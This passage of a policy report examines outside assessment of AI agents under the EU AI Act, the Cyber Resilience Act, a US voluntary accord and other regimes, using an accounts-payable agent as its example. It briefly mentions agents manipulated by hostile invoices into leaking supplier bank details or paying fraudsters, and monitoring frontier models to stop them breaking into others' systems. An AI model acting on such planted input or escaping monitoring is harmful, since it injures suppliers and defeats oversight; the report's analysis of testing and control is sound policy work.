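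Technical standards are supposed to supply much of that detail. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But the standards are late, and in September the European standard on AI logging was still awaiting approval.

The July amendment gives this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, most of which would otherwise have begun in August 2026. The other main reason is that countries were slow to set up the authorities that supervise the system and approve assessors.

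A provider of a biometric system must have it assessed by an outside notified body when there is no harmonised standard to follow, even though that body then has no agreed standard to assess the system against.

None of this is likely to affect the accounts-payable agent, because matching and paying suppliers' invoices isn't among the Act's listed high-risk uses. Under the amendment, a system also isn't a safety component if it is used solely for purposes such as "service efficiency, automation or convenience", unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

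The agent could become high-risk if the vendor added features such as rating the performance of accounts staff or the creditworthiness of suppliers who are sole traders. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. But even if the agent became high-risk, the vendor could do the assessment itself. The finance director's best use of Articles 12 and 15 is probably to copy their requirements into the contract and add the numbers they leave out.

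### The Cyber Resilience Act's product classes

The Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers the security of hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. It requires more outside assessment than the AI Act does, and sorts products by their main function:

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most software | The manufacturer |
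| Important, class I | Password managers, browsers, operating systems | The manufacturer if it fully applies harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent, otherwise a notified body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | An outside assessor in nearly every case |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | An outside assessor, possibly under a compulsory EU certification scheme |

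According to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, manufacturers have had reporting duties since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer's formal declaration covers those requirements. But if the Cyber Resilience Act requires an outside assessor for that class of product, the system still needs one for cybersecurity, even where the AI Act would allow self-assessment.

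The accounts-payable agent runs on the vendor's servers, and the Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover a pure online service. The Act would apply if the vendor also sold a desktop program or plug-in that depended on those servers. The program would probably be an ordinary product, because its main function is to process invoices. Storing a mailbox password wouldn't make it a password manager. The vendor could therefore assess the program without outside help.

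Neither law requires anyone outside the vendor to test this agent with a hostile invoice. The list of products that need an outside assessor includes firewalls, which usually follow rules that an engineer can read, but not agents that read strangers' emails and queue payments. A firewall protects a whole network, which is a reason to treat it more strictly, but legislators also wrote the list before companies commonly gave agents access to payments.

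### The White House accord

The US government has avoided imposing new duties on AI companies. On 29 September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The same day, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short voluntary accord.

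Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

- monitor the models' abilities and behaviour, and stop them from getting into other people's systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
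- have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published dates agreed with the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to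 ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The order of the deadlines is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. This could work well if the auditor first reviewed drafts for gaps, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own work. Since each company sets its own minimum, six favourable reports might also describe six different levels of safety.

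The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and outside review of the auditors' work. She also warns against making assessment too expensive for smaller developers.

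Desai runs Schellman, the first audit firm to join AIUC-1, and the article discloses that the firm sells this kind of assurance. Rules on qualifications would probably bring Schellman business and keep out some competitors. Her criticism is still correct, because an audit at the lowest of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed would satisfy the accord just as fully as a far more thorough one.

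### Illinois, Britain and Singapore

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. Unlike the accord, the law doesn't depend on a company's continued goodwill. But it applies to the company that trains the model, so it places no duty on the accounts-payable vendor.

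Britain and Singapore have concentrated on the supply of competent assessors. In a September 2025 roadmap, the British government planned a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI, but it did not require companies to hire them. Singapore plans to certify AI testing firms, as described in the previous section. If these efforts succeed, a later legal requirement would be easier to meet.

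### What a legal requirement could add

Buyers may not need a law to get outside assessments. If certificates were cheap and reliable, vendors with secure agents would obtain them, and buyers could treat a missing certificate as a warning. Vendors with weak agents would then lose sales even if no law required testing.

Relying on buyers to demand certification works less well when other people bear the losses. Suppose a company's accounts-payable agent leaks the bank details of 3,000 suppliers. The suppliers didn't choose the agent and probably don't know it exists, so they can't demand a certificate. The company cares about their losses only to the extent that it expects complaints, lawsuits or fines. A legal requirement is easier to justify for these losses than for money the company itself pays to a fraudster, which it already has a reason to prevent.

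A legal requirement would also reach vendors that never volunteer for assessment. Edelman's study of website seals showed that a lax voluntary scheme can attract worse applicants than average. If every vendor had to be assessed, certification would no longer depend on which vendors chose to apply.

A legal requirement could also help buyers compare agents, but only if it demanded more than a pass. A regulator could make every vendor report the same figures, such as how many payment tasks testers broke and how much effort their first successful attack took. AIUC-1's certificates don't let buyers make such comparisons. If the law required only a certificate, every agent on the market would have one, and buyers couldn't use certificates to tell which agent was safer.

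Requiring an audit by law also doesn't make it reliable. Gujarat already required pollution audits before Duflo and colleagues changed how the auditors were chosen and paid, and the reports were unreliable. A law that required the accounts-payable vendor to hire an assessor, but let it choose a lenient one, might produce more poor reports.

### Weak criteria, small vendors and scarce assessors

A legal standard can lead providers to do just enough to meet it. *Delegation Rights*, the economics paper on when platforms may refuse agents, illustrates this with a model in which an agent's provider decides how much to invest in its abilities and safety, and gains protection from refusal once it reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is higher than the level the provider would choose with guaranteed access, and certification is still worth the cost, the provider invests just enough to reach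 it, because further investment brings no additional protection. A lower threshold has no separate effect on investment, although protection from refusal still encourages the provider to invest a little more than it would without that protection.

The result suggests that most of the benefit of a requirement depends on setting the right threshold, and the right threshold for resisting attacks changes quickly. Legislators can write a precise rule that soon goes out of date, or a general one that has little practical meaning until someone writes the standards. The EU chose a general rule, Article 15's "appropriate level", and then had to wait for the standards.

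Transitional rules can also discourage improvements. Under the July amendment, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can stay on sale without further certification unless its design changes significantly, in which case all the duties apply. A vendor might therefore put off a redesign that would make its product more secure.

Mandatory assessment would cost small vendors more per customer. If an assessment costs $60,000 a year, a vendor with 300 customers pays $200 per customer, while one with six pays $10,000. The EU has tried to reduce the burden on smaller companies by letting them use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. This reduces paperwork but not the price of a competent attack test. A law could exempt small vendors, but an attacker can steal as much through a small vendor's agent as through a large vendor's if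 both have the same access to a customer's bank account.

There may also be too few assessors. Suppose a law required quarterly attack tests of 1,000 agents, and each test took a team two weeks. The work would take 8,000 team-weeks a year, or about 180 full-time teams. If only the first four companies that CREST accredited to test AI security could do it, each would need about 45 teams. Other competent testers exist, but a sudden requirement would still encourage regulators to accept poorly qualified assessors or very short tests.

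The EU's experience already shows that a legal requirement doesn't create expertise by itself, and the EU has responded with two sensible compromises. Its July amendment lets some notified bodies that assess other products also assess the AI in them for a transitional period, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The EU has also adopted a list of codes for types of AI, so that each body is approved only for the technology it understands.

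### When a certificate gives an agent the right to enter

Outside assessment can affect agents' access to customers even if the law doesn't require it. Suppose the accounts-payable agent logs in to an accounting platform with the buyer's permission. The company that runs the platform sells a competing agent and blocks this one, citing security. The buyer can't easily tell whether the company has found a real danger or wants to keep out a competitor.

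*Delegation Rights* compares three ways to settle such disputes. If the platform decides, it can block an agent after the buyer and the vendor have spent money adapting to the platform, and fear of this makes them invest less. If the buyer decides, the vendor has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and its other users. Under the third, the platform can't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it can still refuse an uncertified one. Certification thus moves bargaining power from the platform to the vendor and the buyer.

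That makes the choice of certifier more important. A platform knows its own systems well, but as a certifier it can set requirements that its competitors can't meet. A government agency has less reason to favour the platform, but may update its rules too slowly. Where the platform competes with the agents, the paper leans towards independent auditors under public oversight, with published standards and a right of appeal.

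Errors in testing would also have larger consequences. In the paper's model, an agent with true risk *K* has at least probability *p* of passing a threshold *T* only if

K ≤ T − F⁻¹(p)

where F⁻¹(p) is the amount that the measurement error stays below with probability *p*. Suppose agents pass if their measured attack success rate is at most 2%, and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. An agent needs a true rate of about 1.2% or less to have a 95% chance of passing. A vendor whose agent meets the standard exactly would fail half the time and could lose access to its customers. Equally, an agent that is slightly too risky would often pass, and the platform would then find it harder to refuse.

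The paper also simulates an online shopping market with an assumed value of $50 billion a year. Certification produced $2.8 billion more a year than the better of the other two arrangements. Before costs, the paper attributes $3.73 billion to the recovery of productive investment and only $0.05 billion directly to lower risk. These figures depend on assumed parameters, and the model doesn't separate investment in safety from investment in usefulness. But they suggest that a certificate can be worth a great deal to vendors even if it makes agents only slightly safer. Vendors might therefore support a certification law mainly to gain access to platforms.

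### What evidence would settle the question

Supporters and opponents of a legal requirement disagree mostly about its effects, and the Cyber Resilience Act will soon make it possible to measure some of them. Manufacturers must now report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Outside assessment becomes compulsory for some products 15 months after that duty began, so authorities will have figures from before and after the change.

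Researchers could compare firewalls and other class II products with class I products whose manufacturers assess themselves. If exploited vulnerabilities fell from 12 to 7 per 100 class II products but only from 9 to 7 per 100 class I products, the larger fall in class II would be some evidence that outside assessment helps. Comparing the changes is better than comparing the totals because class II products may attract more attackers. The comparison would still need care, since class I products without harmonised standards will also go to outside assessors, and manufacturers may improve their products before the deadline. The authorities would have to publish figures on exploited vulnerabilities by class.

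A regulator could test whether required assessment makes AI agents more secure by introducing the requirement in stages, with vendors assigned at random to an early or a late group. The same testers would attack agents from both groups before the late group's assessments began. The regulator would also need to record what the assessments cost, how long vendors waited for them and how many small vendors left the market.

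Under the AI Act, the Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to more high-risk uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The case for extending the requirement would be strong if outside assessors regularly found serious faults that self-assessment had missed, and vendors could get an assessment within a few weeks. If assessors found little new, or vendors had to wait a year, it would be better to spend the money on more assessors and better tests.
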